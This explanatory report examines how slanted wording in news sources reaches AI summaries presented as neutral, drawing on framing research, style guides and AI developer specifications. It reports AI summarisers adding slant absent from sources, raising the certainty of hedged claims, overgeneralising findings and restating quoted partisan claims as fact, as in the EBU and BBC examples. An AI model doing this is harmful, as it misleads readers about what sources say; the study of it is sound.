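# How Pejorative and Partisan Wording in Sources Reaches AI Summaries Presented as Neutral

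## What does it mean for a source's slant to carry over into a neutral summary?

An AI summary is a short text that a language model writes from one or more longer texts. Browsers such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge offer summaries of the open page, search engines show them above the list of links, and chatbots write them on request. An AI search system searches the web, reads some of the results and writes an answer from them. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) reported that 57% of people surveyed across nine countries had seen or engaged with AI answers or summaries in search during the previous week. That figure covers searches on every subject, including recipes. In the six countries with earlier data, 9% of respondents used AI for news, up from 3% in 2024.

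AI summaries have no byline and no declared politics, and many readers seem to take them as impartial. *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026) cites a small January 2026 study in which many respondents worried about political bias in traditional news but viewed chatbots as "neutral". The articles being summarised are often slanted. When a reporter uses an insulting nickname for a governor, the summariser can repeat it, soften it or drop it. It can also add slant to a neutral article.

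### One article, four summaries

In an invented example, a reporter writes that Governor "Tax-and-Spend Tara" Lind "rammed her job-killing levy" through the senate, 31 to 29. The reporter then quotes an opposition senator, who also uses the nickname and calls the levy "job-killing", and two business owners who expect to lay people off. A single paragraph near the end gives the other side, Lind's argument that the money will keep rural hospitals open. Four summaries of this article might read as follows.

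| Summary | Text |
|---|---|
| Copied | Governor "Tax-and-Spend Tara" Lind rammed her job-killing levy through the senate, 31 to 29. She argues that it will keep rural hospitals open. |
| Attributed | The senate passed Governor Tara Lind's levy, 31 to 29. Her opponents call her "Tax-and-Spend Tara" and the levy "job-killing". She argues that it will keep rural hospitals open. |
| Reworded | The senate passed Governor Tara Lind's levy, 31 to 29. Opponents expect it to cost jobs. She argues that it will keep rural hospitals open. |
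| One-sided | The senate passed Governor Tara Lind's levy, 31 to 29. Opponents expect it to cost jobs, and two business owners expect to lay people off. |

Slant is any feature of a text that favours one political side. *Wording slant* comes from particular words, so an editor could remove it by changing them. The article's opening sentence is full of it. "Rammed" and "job-killing" are loaded terms, which express a judgement about what they refer to. The nickname is a pejorative label, a loaded term that belittles the person it names. *Selection slant* comes from which facts and voices a writer includes, and it can exist without any loaded terms. The reporter on the Lind story, for example, gives space to three people against the levy and one for it.

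*Carry-over* is slant from the source that remains in the summary without being toned down. The copied summary is the clear example. The reworded summary is less slanted than its source, which is called *attenuation*.

The one-sided summary is worded as plainly as the reworded summary, so on wording it also counts as attenuation. But it leaves out the argument about hospitals, which the reporter did print, so its readers get a more lopsided story than the article's readers did. This is *introduced slant*, meaning slant in the summary that the source did not have. If the article had also left out the hospital argument, the same summary would be a case of carry-over, so nobody can tell the two apart by reading the summary alone. A single overall slant score could also show no change, because the more neutral wording could offset the more one-sided selection.

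*Attribution* means saying whose word or claim something is, so that the summariser does not assert it. The attributed summary does not fit neatly into either carry-over or attenuation, because it repeats the insult without endorsing it. The attribution is accurate only if the senator used those words. If only the reporter used the nickname, "her opponents call her" would be an invention, and the summary would lose *faithfulness*, the degree to which its content is supported by its source.

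Slant like this can favour either party. In another invented article, slanted the other way, a reporter writes that Governor "Billionaire Bob" Harlan "forced his school-gutting tax giveaway" through the senate, 31 to 29. The reporter quotes a teachers' union and two parents against the tax cut, and only at the end gives Harlan's argument that lower taxes will bring employers to the state. A summariser has the same four options here. Readers who are bothered by only one of the two nicknames can see from their own reaction how hard slant is to judge.

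### Where the distinctions come from

The broadest of these ideas is framing, which means presenting an event so that one interpretation stands out, through wording, emphasis or omission. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, tried to define the term, which scholars in several fields were using loosely. He described framing as "selection and salience". A writer selects some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem, its cause, who is to blame or what to do about it. Placement and repetition both raise salience, so a nickname in the first line stands out more than the same nickname in paragraph twelve. Entman criticised researchers who simply tally positive and negative terms, because they miss these differences in salience.

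His best-known illustration contains no loaded words. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When it was described as leaving 400 to die, 22% did. Both descriptions give the same outcome. Wording can therefore be slanted without loaded words, and "passed by only two votes" and "won a majority" could have a similar effect in describing the senate's 31 to 29 vote.

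Entman treated what a frame omits as equal in importance to what it includes. He wrote that news coverage of the US debate before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war likely later, and left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A reporter could quote both camps fairly, follow every rule of objective journalism, and still omit that third option. A model that summarises such an article well will repeat the omission, and nothing in the article indicates what is missing.

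Slanted wording at least leaves traces. *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) studied it through Wikipedia edits. Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view, and its volunteer editors often note in a comment when they change a passage to comply. From 7,464 articles with a history of neutrality disputes, the dataset contains 16,819 such edits, each with the wording before and after.

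In a sample of 100 edits, the researchers found that 57% corrected framing bias, meaning words that openly take a side or add force. One editor changed "McMansions" to "homes", and another changed "liberated" to "captured" in a description of Israeli forces taking eastern Jerusalem. The other 43% corrected epistemological bias, where the wording implies that a disputed proposition is true or casts doubt on an accepted one. An editor changed "murdered" to "killed", because murder implies an unlawful and premeditated killing. Another changed "was coerced into accepting a plea bargain" to "accepted a plea bargain".

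The Lind sentence contains both types. The nickname is the same type as "McMansions". "Rammed" works like "coerced", since it implies that the bill passed and adds that someone forced it through. "Job-killing levy" presupposes that the levy destroys jobs, which the two sides dispute. "Job-killing" is harder to clean up than the nickname because deleting it removes a factual claim along with the insult. The reworded summary keeps the claim as a prediction and names who makes it.

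Verbs of speech can be loaded as well. Wikipedia editors replaced "claimed" with "stated" where "claimed" cast doubt on a speaker, and changed "pointed out" to "said" where it gave a speaker too much credit. Suppose that in a summary, opponents "point out" that the levy will eliminate jobs, while Lind "claims" that it will save hospitals. Both sides get an attributed sentence, but the verbs make the opponents sound more credible.

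Much slanted wording is hard to spot. Recasens and colleagues showed online workers 230 sentences, each containing a biased word that an editor had later removed, and asked them to find the word. The workers' most common answer was right for 37% of the sentences. Checking the sentences against Wikipedia's list of words to avoid identified the word in 10%. Biased words would presumably be easier to spot in partisan news, since these sentences came from an encyclopedia whose writers were trying to be neutral. Still, a filter that covered every political nickname would miss much of the slanted wording.

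The split between wording and selection comes mostly from *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019). They built BASIL, a dataset of 300 news articles covering 100 events, with one article per event from each of Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Annotators who did not know which outlet had published each article marked every passage that tended to sway a reader's feelings about one of the main people or groups in the story. Of the 1,727 passages they marked, 478 showed *lexical bias*, which comes from how a writer phrases something and can be edited out without changing the meaning. The other 1,249 showed *informational bias*, which is tangential, speculative or background content that pushes the reader's opinion one way.

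One example comes from a Fox News article on Democratic presidential candidates who were demanding the release of the Mueller report, the special counsel's findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The article mentions that several candidates used petitions on the subject to gather new supporters and their email addresses. That detail would be harmless in an article about campaigning, but here it makes the demand look opportunistic, and rewording it would not change that impression.

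Lexical bias closely matches wording slant. Informational bias matches only part of selection slant, because annotators can't highlight a sentence that was left out. *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024), a later study that uses BASIL, describes informational bias as selectively including or omitting information, which is closer to Entman and to selection slant as used here.

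Removing all the lexical bias from those 300 articles would leave 72% of the marked passages, so cleaning up a summary's language may not remove its slant. This figure counts passages and doesn't measure how strongly each one affects a reader. Attribution would not remove the rest either, because 48.7% of the informational bias was inside quotations, and Fan and colleagues think outlets choose opinionated quotes to stand in for their own views. Lexical bias is concentrated in the first quarter of an article, as in the Lind story, while informational bias can appear anywhere.

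BASIL also shows how unreliable these judgements are. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, two annotators working separately scored 0.34 on informational bias and 0.14 on lexical bias, and they agreed on final labels only after discussing their differences. When they could not agree whether a detail was relevant background or bias, they checked the other two articles on the same event and treated the detail as probably relevant if another outlet had included it. A browser that summarises one open page cannot make this comparison, but an AI search system might be able to if the pages it finds do not all lean the same way.

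### Errors, model politics and slanted questions

The copied summary matches its source throughout, so a check for faithfulness would pass it even though it repeats the nickname. A summary that put the senate vote on the wrong day would contain an error but no slant. This is a reason to score accuracy and slant separately, as *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) did in its audit of three AI browsers.

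Introduced slant can also pass a fact-check. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compare two summaries of a BBC story about meat in South Africa. The human-written one reports that, according to a study, shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages. A model's version describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal". Both can be compatible with the facts, but only the model's wording prompts the reader to feel a certain way about them. Because the comparison is with a human summary rather than the full article, the model may have added the idea of a scandal or picked it up from the BBC's text.

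Carry-over can happen without the model having a political leaning of its own, meaning a tendency to favour one side across many answers, whatever the source text. A program that copied the first sentence of every article would have no politics, but it would carry over both Lind's nickname and Harlan's. A leaning could appear as unequal treatment, for instance if a model reworded "Tax-and-Spend Tara" but copied "Billionaire Bob". One pair would prove little, since paired words such as "rammed" and "forced" may not be equally strong, but a large set of well-matched pairs could distinguish a model that copies from one that takes sides.

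Slant can also come from the person asking. The question "why did Lind ram through her job-killing levy?" contains two loaded terms, and if they reappear in the answer, they may have come from the question rather than the source. A question's wording can also affect which pages a system finds. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, examined word embeddings, which represent words as points in space and put words from similar contexts close together. They found that political phrases clustered by party as strongly as by subject. They warned that in a search engine built on such embeddings, a query for "taxpayer-funded healthcare" could bring up articles about "horror stories" at least as readily as articles about "affordable healthcare". Any slant in the resulting answer would then carry over from the pages, but those pages would have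 been retrieved because of the user's wording. To measure carry-over by itself, an auditor has to keep the request fixed, ideally as plain as "summarise this page", and change only the article.

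## What should a neutral summary do with a loaded word?

Carrying over a source's loaded wording is a fault only if the summariser should have handled it differently. When the summariser reaches "job-killing levy" in the article about Governor Lind, it can keep the term, attribute it, replace it or drop it, and each option has a drawback.

| Option | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The senate passed the job-killing levy. | The summariser asserts a disputed claim as its own, and readers can't tell where it came from. |
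| Attribute | The senate passed the levy, which an opposition senator called "job-killing". | The sentence is longer and repeats the jibe to a new audience. It is false if the senator never used the term. |
| Replace | The senate passed the levy, which opponents expect to cost jobs. | Readers don't learn how harsh the source was, and new wording can have a slant of its own. |
| Drop | The senate passed the levy. | The opponents' argument about jobs disappears. |

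Two terms in the same sentence can need different treatment. A summary can drop "Tax-and-Spend Tara" and lose almost nothing, because "Governor Tara Lind" identifies the same person, but dropping "job-killing" favors Lind unless the summary mentions jobs elsewhere. The right treatment also depends on the story. If the senate had reprimanded a member for using the nickname, the summary would need to include it to make sense.

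### What encyclopedias and news agencies choose

Wikipedia's style guide advises editors to avoid value-laden labels such as "cult", "racist", "terrorist" and "freedom fighter" unless reliable sources widely apply them to the subject. Even then, editors should attribute the label in the text. Wikipedia's neutrality policy is more lenient about names, and lets editors use one that some people consider biased if reliable sources use it widely and readers will recognise it. The policy's examples include "Boston Massacre" and "Teapot Dome scandal". Both contain a judgement, but a blander name would leave many readers unsure which event the writer meant.

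The handbook of the news agency Reuters lets reporters write about terrorism in general, but they may not use "terrorist" in Reuters' own voice to describe a specific person, group or attack. They keep the word in direct quotations, and in indirect speech they must make clear that it is the speaker's.

The Associated Press (AP) chose to replace the term "illegal immigrant". In April 2013 it told reporters to use "illegal" to describe actions, not people, except in direct quotations. They could still write about "illegal immigration", or about someone living in a country illegally. AP also ruled out "undocumented", the word many immigrant advocates prefer.

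Wikipedia's test requires knowing whether reliable sources widely use a label. An editor can look that up, but a browser that summarises one open page has only that page and what the model learned in training. Reuters' rule is easier to automate because the article usually shows who used the word.

### What AI developers and governments ask for

Anthropic publishes a description of how its Claude models should behave and uses it in training them. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to "adopt neutral terminology over politically-loaded terminology where possible", which favors replacing loaded words. The same sentence also asks for accuracy and comprehensiveness on politically sensitive topics, which can conflict with replacing those words. A comprehensive account of the Lind debate might include the nickname, since her opponents campaign with it. The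 sentence also doesn't specify whether "terminology" covers words that Claude is reporting from somebody else's article.

All of this is a default that businesses building products on Claude can change. Askell and colleagues give the example of a debate-practice service whose operator openly wants one-sided material.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules of an earlier version. Under that heading, OpenAI asks its models to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly and to give more attention to views with better evidence. This rule is mostly about what to include and emphasise, whereas Anthropic's phrase about terminology concerns wording.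 Users can override the rule, for example by asking for a summary of an editorial that keeps its angry tone, because OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats user-level defaults as choices that will not suit everyone.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Read literally, that exception might cover a nickname that a model copies from an article the user supplied.

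Supporters of the order could point to real failures. Google's Gemini had generated historically inaccurate images of Nazis and America's founders, possibly because its developers had overcorrected for racial bias. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* accepts that chatbots have tended to lean liberal, sometimes by design, but objects that the order presents conservative values as neutrality. The order's examples of ideological bias include "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Americans disagree along party lines about how much systemic racism exists, so a rule that treats either the concept or doubts about it as bias takes a side. The order's wording is also loaded, since many transgender people regard "transgenderism" as derogatory.

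The order may not have changed much. Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025 and found no evidence that the mainstream ones had moved to the right, except for Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. But a quiz is a weak guide to how a model handles someone else's article. The researchers consider perfect neutrality unattainable and want companies to approximate it, for instance by presenting all reasonable viewpoints, labelling biased output or declining to answer. Declining doesn't help someone who wants a page summarised. Labelling is more promising, because a summary can do it in six words, such as "this article argues against the levy".

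### The case for keeping the source's slant

Some researchers think slant belongs in the summary because it is part of what the author wrote. Someone who asks for a summary of an editorial attacking the levy needs to learn that it is an attack. A bland summary would misreport the editorial and could make a partisan website look impartial to readers who never click through.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) make this argument about political news in *P^3SUM*. They had six systems, including two early OpenAI models, summarise 500 news articles. A classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) then labelled every article and summary as left, centre or right. The summary's label differed from its article's in more than half of the cases. The same was true of 57% and 61% of the human-written reference summaries in two standard datasets. Some of these differences are probably the classifier's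 mistakes, since a summary gives it much less text to judge than a full article.

Their system, P3Sum, writes by diffusion, a technique better known from image generators. It starts with random noise in place of words and refines the whole text over 1,000 steps. At each step the classifier scores how well the current draft fits the political label of the article, and the program adjusts the draft to raise that score:

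*new draft = draft + λ × gradient of the classifier's score for the article's label*

The "draft" is a grid of numbers, one for every possible word at every position. The gradient is the direction of change in those numbers that raises the score fastest, and λ sets how strongly the program changes them in that direction. With diffusion, the classifier can score a complete draft each time, whereas an ordinary chatbot writes one word after another, so a classifier steering it could score only the beginning of the text.

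P3Sum's summaries kept the article's label 54% to 55% of the time on three datasets, while the best competitor on each did so 49% to 54% of the time. Without steering, P3Sum's rate on one dataset fell from 54% to 34%, about what guessing among three labels would give, so the steering clearly had an effect. But P3Sum's lead over other systems was small, and the test favoured it because Liu and colleagues scored the summaries with the same classifier that had steered them. Telling other models to respect the article's political bias sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

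Human reviewers also checked P3Sum's summaries of 150 articles and found that 59% kept the author's stance but only 49% were faithful to the facts. The system had scored 0.93 out of 1 on an automatic factuality test with another dataset. In one failure, P3Sum summarised a left-leaning article about Barack Obama's proposal to continue tax cuts for most families. The summary included the claim that Obama "has earned less than $250,000", and the classifier labelled the summary right-leaning.

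P3Sum is a small model from 2023, so its factual errors are a poor guide to current systems. Its target is a more lasting problem, because a three-way political label can't measure whether a summary keeps the author's reasons, and a summary that loses those hasn't kept the author's stance. For example, a summariser could replace the Lind article's argument about jobs with an unrelated complaint about Lind's party without changing the label.

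Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, studied moral framing, which presents an action or situation as right or wrong. Their opening example is a 2002 Kyodo News report in which environmental groups denounced a US climate plan. As a summary, "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be accurate, but readers would not learn how strongly the groups had condemned the plan, or that the journalist had chosen to quote them word for word.

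The researchers used 400 news articles in which annotators had marked the morally loaded words, and set aside 60 for testing. Three models summarised each test article in up to 200 words under five instructions. One was only to summarise the article, and another was to preserve the author's moral framing. The other three added a list of morally loaded words to keep where possible. The list came from the model itself, a classifier or the human annotators.

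The test articles contained about 19 of these words on average. Under the plain instruction, Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, kept about 6. It kept about 9 when given the classifier's list and about 10 when given the annotators' list. Automatic scores for summary quality barely changed with either list. Much of the loss under the plain instruction happens because a long article is being shortened.

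Crowd workers highlighted the passages they considered morally framed, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary preserved them. They gave plain summaries an average of 3.15 and summaries made with the classifier's list 3.40. Eight media researchers, who rated summaries of 24 articles, gave the same two methods 2.83 and 3.96. The number of moral words a summary kept did not predict the crowd's ratings of individual articles, so counting those words is a poor substitute for asking readers.

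Asking models to preserve framing also led them to add moral framing that the article did not contain. The media researchers commented on why they had scored summaries differently, and Liscio and colleagues sorted the comments into categories. Added moral framing accounted for 14% of the comments on summaries from the simple request to preserve framing, 23% when the model had chosen its own word list, and under 3% with the plain instruction or the classifier's list. One summary introduced slant by calling a development "a blow for the Trump campaign", which the article had not said.

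### Where attribution fails

Attributing a loaded word to its source seems to satisfy both sides. Readers of "The article, which opposes the levy, calls it 'job-killing'" learn where the article stands, and the summariser takes no position. Liscio and colleagues similarly suggest showing a summary that keeps the framing beside a neutralised one. Attribution is probably the best default for opinion pieces, which have a known author and an openly stated position. It is less reliable for news reports and for answers that an AI search system assembles from several pages.

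Attribution has to be accurate. "Critics call the levy job-killing" is misleading if only one senator said it. Quoting a source's words can also misrepresent what was said. In the Kyodo report, protesters said it was "very regrettable that the United States has taken a negative stand". A model instructed to keep moral words wrote that they had called the US alternative a "regrettable" and "negative" stand, with each word in its own quotation marks. Both words were in the original, but the model combined them into a new statement. Models can also drop the hedges that mark a claim as somebody's opinion. One of the media researchers complained that a summary had lost the article's speculative tone and presented everything as fact.

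Loose grammar can also make an attribution unclear. In "Opponents condemned the job-killing levy", readers cannot tell whether "job-killing" is the opponents' word or the summariser's. Reuters' rule on indirect speech guards against this ambiguity.

Uneven attribution slants a summary even when it contains no loaded words. "Opponents believe the levy will eliminate jobs. It will keep rural hospitals open" presents one prediction as a belief and the other as a fact. Attributing a settled fact also misleads. If a court has convicted a mayor of fraud, "critics say the mayor committed fraud" presents the verdict as an allegation.

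Attribution also does not correct selection slant. A summariser could accurately quote the opposition senator and both business owners in the Lind article, and they would still outnumber Lind three to one.

### Official names, harsh facts and missing neutral words

In 2025 Republicans in Congress named their main tax and spending bill the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, after President Trump's phrase for it. "Beautiful" is a judgement, but under Wikipedia's rule on names a summariser should keep the name, because news coverage used it constantly and many readers would not recognise "the 2025 reconciliation law". Senate Democrats used a procedural objection to strike the short title from the text before the final vote, so Public Law 119-21 has no short title. Federal agencies and journalists still used the name afterwards.

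The Inflation Reduction Act, the climate, health and tax law that Democrats passed in 2022, raises the same problem because its name makes an economic claim that Republicans dispute. In both cases a summariser can give the name once, as a name, and then describe the law. It should not write that Congress "passed a beautiful bill" or "acted to reduce inflation" just because the law's name says so. The description can also favour one side. Supporters of the 2025 law would mention its tax cuts first and opponents its cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, so a summariser with room for only one provision has to make a political choice.

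Some harsh words are correct. One Wikipedia editor in the study by Recasens and colleagues changed "murdered" to "killed", which is sensible before a trial. Once a jury has convicted someone of murder, "killed" is less accurate, because people also kill by accident. A summariser should then keep "murdered", even if it makes the person look bad.

A court verdict provides a public test for "murderer" or "fraudster", but there is no agreed test for "racist", "extremist" or "radical", even though people who apply these labels to a politician often feel certain. If the source describes the conduct behind such a label, a summariser can often report that conduct. Suppose the Lind article had cited a budget office forecast of 4,000 lost jobs. A summary could give the forecast and say who made it, and readers could decide whether "job-killing" was fair. If the article contains only the label, the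 best a summariser can do is attribute it.

In other disputes, every common term belongs to one side. *Bridging Dictionary* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2024) presents a reference tool built from 4.7 million tweets from each US party's supporters during the 2020 election. It covers 796 terms that Republicans and Democrats use at different rates or with different sentiment. Its examples of partisan language include "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens", which refer to the same people with different connotations. A model that changes "illegal aliens" to "undocumented immigrants" replaces one side's term with the other's. Many conservatives would reasonably say this introduces slant, and many liberals would object to the opposite edit for the same reason.

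AP's approach of describing the conduct works fairly well here, although "people living in the country illegally" is long and will not please everyone. The tool from Jiang and colleagues also suggests alternative terms, but they tested it with only one professional journalist, so it is hard to know how good the suggestions are. Language also changes quickly, so a list based on tweets from 2020 will miss newer slogans.

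Place names are harder, because a description can rarely replace them. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the federal government to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. AP kept the old name and acknowledged the new one, and the White House responded by restricting AP journalists' access to events. A summariser could use each source's name for a place, which would give readers different names on different pages, or apply one rule to every article. A single rule will still annoy some people, but outsiders can check whether the summariser applies it to left-wing and right-wing sources alike.

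### A euphemism in the place of an opposing view

Mild wording can be slanted too. In March 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* introduced Insights, an AI feature that labelled the political position of opinion articles and listed other views beneath them. Under a column by Gustavo Arellano about the Ku Klux Klan's place on Anaheim's city council in the 1920s, Insights included local historical accounts that presented the Klan of that period as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change rather than an "explicitly hate-driven movement". Journalists circulated the passage online, and the newspaper removed Insights from the column.

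The passage was less crude than many people assumed, because it attributed the euphemism to local accounts and added that they minimised the Klan's ideological threat. Arellano wrote that the AI had got this right, since people in Orange County had played down the local Klan for a century. The damage came from presenting the euphemism as the other side of the argument, when his column was about the city's neglect of that past and the euphemism was an example of it. A format that calls for opposing views will produce them even when the only ones available are euphemisms. AI search answers that set out "both sides" of a question run the same risk.

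## Why does a source's wording survive summarisation?

A model can copy "Tax-and-Spend Tara" into a summary without having any political leaning, because the nickname is in the source, attached to a name that the summary has to include. Automatic scores can also reward copying. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation, mostly on scientific and medical texts and political questions, but other parts are still guesswork.

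### From the article to the summary

When someone asks a browser to summarise an open article, the browser gives the model an instruction and the article's text. The model writes the summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the instruction, the article and the summary so far, so phrases from the article are more likely to appear. When the summary reaches the governor's name, "Tax-and-Spend Tara" and "Tara Lind" are both likely continuations.

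A short summary has room for only a few of an article's facts. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined which facts models keep, using summaries of different lengths and questions about the original text. The models followed a clear order of priority, but the frequency of a kind of information in a genre did not by itself predict its place in that order. *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (2025) found that models' news summaries often focused on different events than human-written summaries did.

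Those results concern facts and events, so they don't show which loaded terms survive. A plausible guess is that a loaded term survives more easily when it is attached to something the summary has to mention. The nickname is part of the main person's name, and "rammed" is the verb that reports the vote. A jibe in the twelfth paragraph about Lind's holiday home would probably disappear with the rest of that paragraph.

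After selecting the facts, the model often states them in the source's words. *Reading Subtext* (2024) measured copying in three models' summaries of short stories. GPT-4's summaries contained, on average, an exact match almost six words long, which is long enough to include a phrase like "rammed her job-killing levy through". None of the summaries put copied text in quotation marks.

Newer models differ in how much wording they copy from the source. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared short summaries of scientific abstracts and found that Llama 4 and gpt-oss used the most original phrasing, while Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 copied more. Two models with the same political bias could therefore carry over different amounts of loaded wording.

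When a system summarises several articles together, their order also affects the summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that news summaries matched the first article most closely, particularly in meaning. If the slanted article about Lind came first, the summary might favour its version of events.

### Why copying is the safe choice

A tool may check the finished summary against the article or simply display it. Developers also score summaries to compare models and sometimes to train them. The common scores do little to reward removing a loaded term.

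Older scores such as ROUGE count the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. Copying a pejorative nickname from the source raises a model's score if the reference summary also uses it. Otherwise, the nickname counts as unmatched text, the same as a harmless extra word.

Newer scores measure support from the source instead. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, describe a version for long documents. For each sentence of the summary, a program finds the most similar passages in the source, scores how well each one supports the sentence, and keeps the best result:

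*sentence score = highest value of M(sentence, passage) among the passages found*

M is any automatic measure of how well the article supports a summary sentence, and the summary's score is the average over its sentences. A sentence copied from the article matches its evidence exactly, so it should score near the maximum. A reworded sentence such as "The senate passed Governor Lind's levy" can match that score but cannot beat it by much.

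Rewording a summary can even lower its score. Mujahid and colleagues edited summaries of stories, court judgments and computer science papers in seven ways that preserved the meaning, such as swapping in synonyms. Scores on all six support measures they tested changed to some degree. MiniCheck scores barely changed for most edits, but AlignScore scores dropped sharply when the researchers paraphrased legal summaries.

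Copying from the source can also give a summary a higher score than it deserves. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added random sentences from the source to summaries that contained errors. On most of the measures they tested, this often raised the score at least as much as having a person correct the error. Asking GPT-4o-mini to judge consistency was more robust, but the model sometimes relied on its own knowledge. It preferred the unsupported summary in 3.1% of cases when the source contradicted well-known facts, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

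None of these faithfulness scores subtracts points for a loaded term as such. It is less certain whether they cause today's models to copy. *FEQA* (2020) found that systems that copied whole sentences were largely faithful to the source, while systems that rephrased were less so. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) tested the effect of training more directly, by further training models on sets of example summaries that copied to different degrees. Models trained on the sets with more copying produced summaries that copied more and scored higher for faithfulness. So training examples can teach copying, at least in older systems. Current chatbots are also trained on people's ratings of their answers. Those ratings may favour the source's wording, but this is conjecture.

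### How a quotation becomes a fact

Even a model that copies selectively can worsen an article's slant by losing track of who said what. Suppose the opposition senator in the Lind article also predicts that some small firms could close. A summariser could shorten the sentence reporting this in two steps.

| Words | Sentence | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | An opposition senator said the levy was "job-killing" and could force some small firms to close. | Nothing |
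| 11 | Critics say the job-killing levy could force small firms to close. | The speaker, the quotation marks and "some" |
| 9 | The job-killing levy will force small firms to close. | "Critics say" and "could" |

The final version presents one politician's attack as fact, without attribution. Saving space explains only part of the change, since replacing "could" with "will" saves no words.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models make a text sound more or less certain. Five models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings, and also rewrote them as if for the *New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each original with its rewrite, without labels showing which was which, and judged which one sounded more certain. The researchers counted every case where this difference was not zero:

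*δ = certainty of the rewrite − certainty of the original*

Depending on the model, certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the paraphrases and 44% to 75% of the news versions. Three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two did each about equally often. The same judge found a change in 24% of human-written news reports on the same findings, although those writers had different information and aims.

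The pattern also appeared in longer texts. When models reworked 500 academic abstracts, in tasks that included summarising, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match, with 3.1 to 11.3 increases for every decrease. The overall direction is more trustworthy than any single verdict, because Belem and colleagues had not validated the judge against people on these longer texts, and human raters agreed only weakly even on single sentences (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement).

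Belem and colleagues also tested some explanations for the gain in certainty. Differences in length did not fully account for it. Random word choice did not explain it either, since distortion increased when they made the models always pick the most likely next token. Whether a model itself supported the claim made little difference. If that holds for politics, models would drop hedges from claims on both sides, but the test covered only scientific claims. Models may also have learned the confident style of science journalism, or training on people's ratings may have favoured decisive answers, but these two explanations are untested.

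Summaries can also apply to a whole group what the source says about only a few people. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts to find conclusions that had become broader, for instance because a model had dropped a number or restated a past result as a general truth. For medical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Claude models were an exception in the tests on abstracts, with no significant difference from the originals. The most common change was to drop a quantity. In the Lind article, that would turn "two business owners expect to lay people off" into "business owners expect to lay people off", which would make the opposition sound much larger.

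### Lost attribution in news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to study the problem in news. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant problems with separating opinion from fact in 6% of answers to the main set of questions. The rate ranged from 1% to 17% between broadcasters, perhaps partly because they applied the standard differently. These figures include only serious problems, so they can't be compared directly with the much higher rates in Belem and colleagues' experiment.

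Some answers in the EBU and BBC study turned quoted claims into statements of fact. Copilot wrote that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", a claim from an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. In another answer, it presented the White House's explanation of how President Trump had calculated his tariffs as fact, although several economists had disputed it. Gemini wrote that Hungary had passed a "slave law" on overtime. It kept the quotation marks but didn't say who had used the phrase, so readers could easily have attributed it to the Swedish broadcaster SVT.

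Promotional language can also pass from a source into an AI summary. When asked where the 2026 World Cup would take place, Copilot used only pages from FIFA, football's governing body, and called the tournament a "historic event for global football". Radio-Canada's evaluators blamed the promotional tone on FIFA's press releases.

An automatic check might miss these errors. Many measures of whether a source supports a summary rely on entailment models, which predict whether one sentence follows from another. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) includes the sentence "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing". People recognised that this does not establish that she stole, but both a language model and an entailment model treated the theft as a fact. People make similar mistakes. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by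 Ross and Pavlick with 137 verbs, in which both people and the early language model BERT tended to treat what followed the verb as true.

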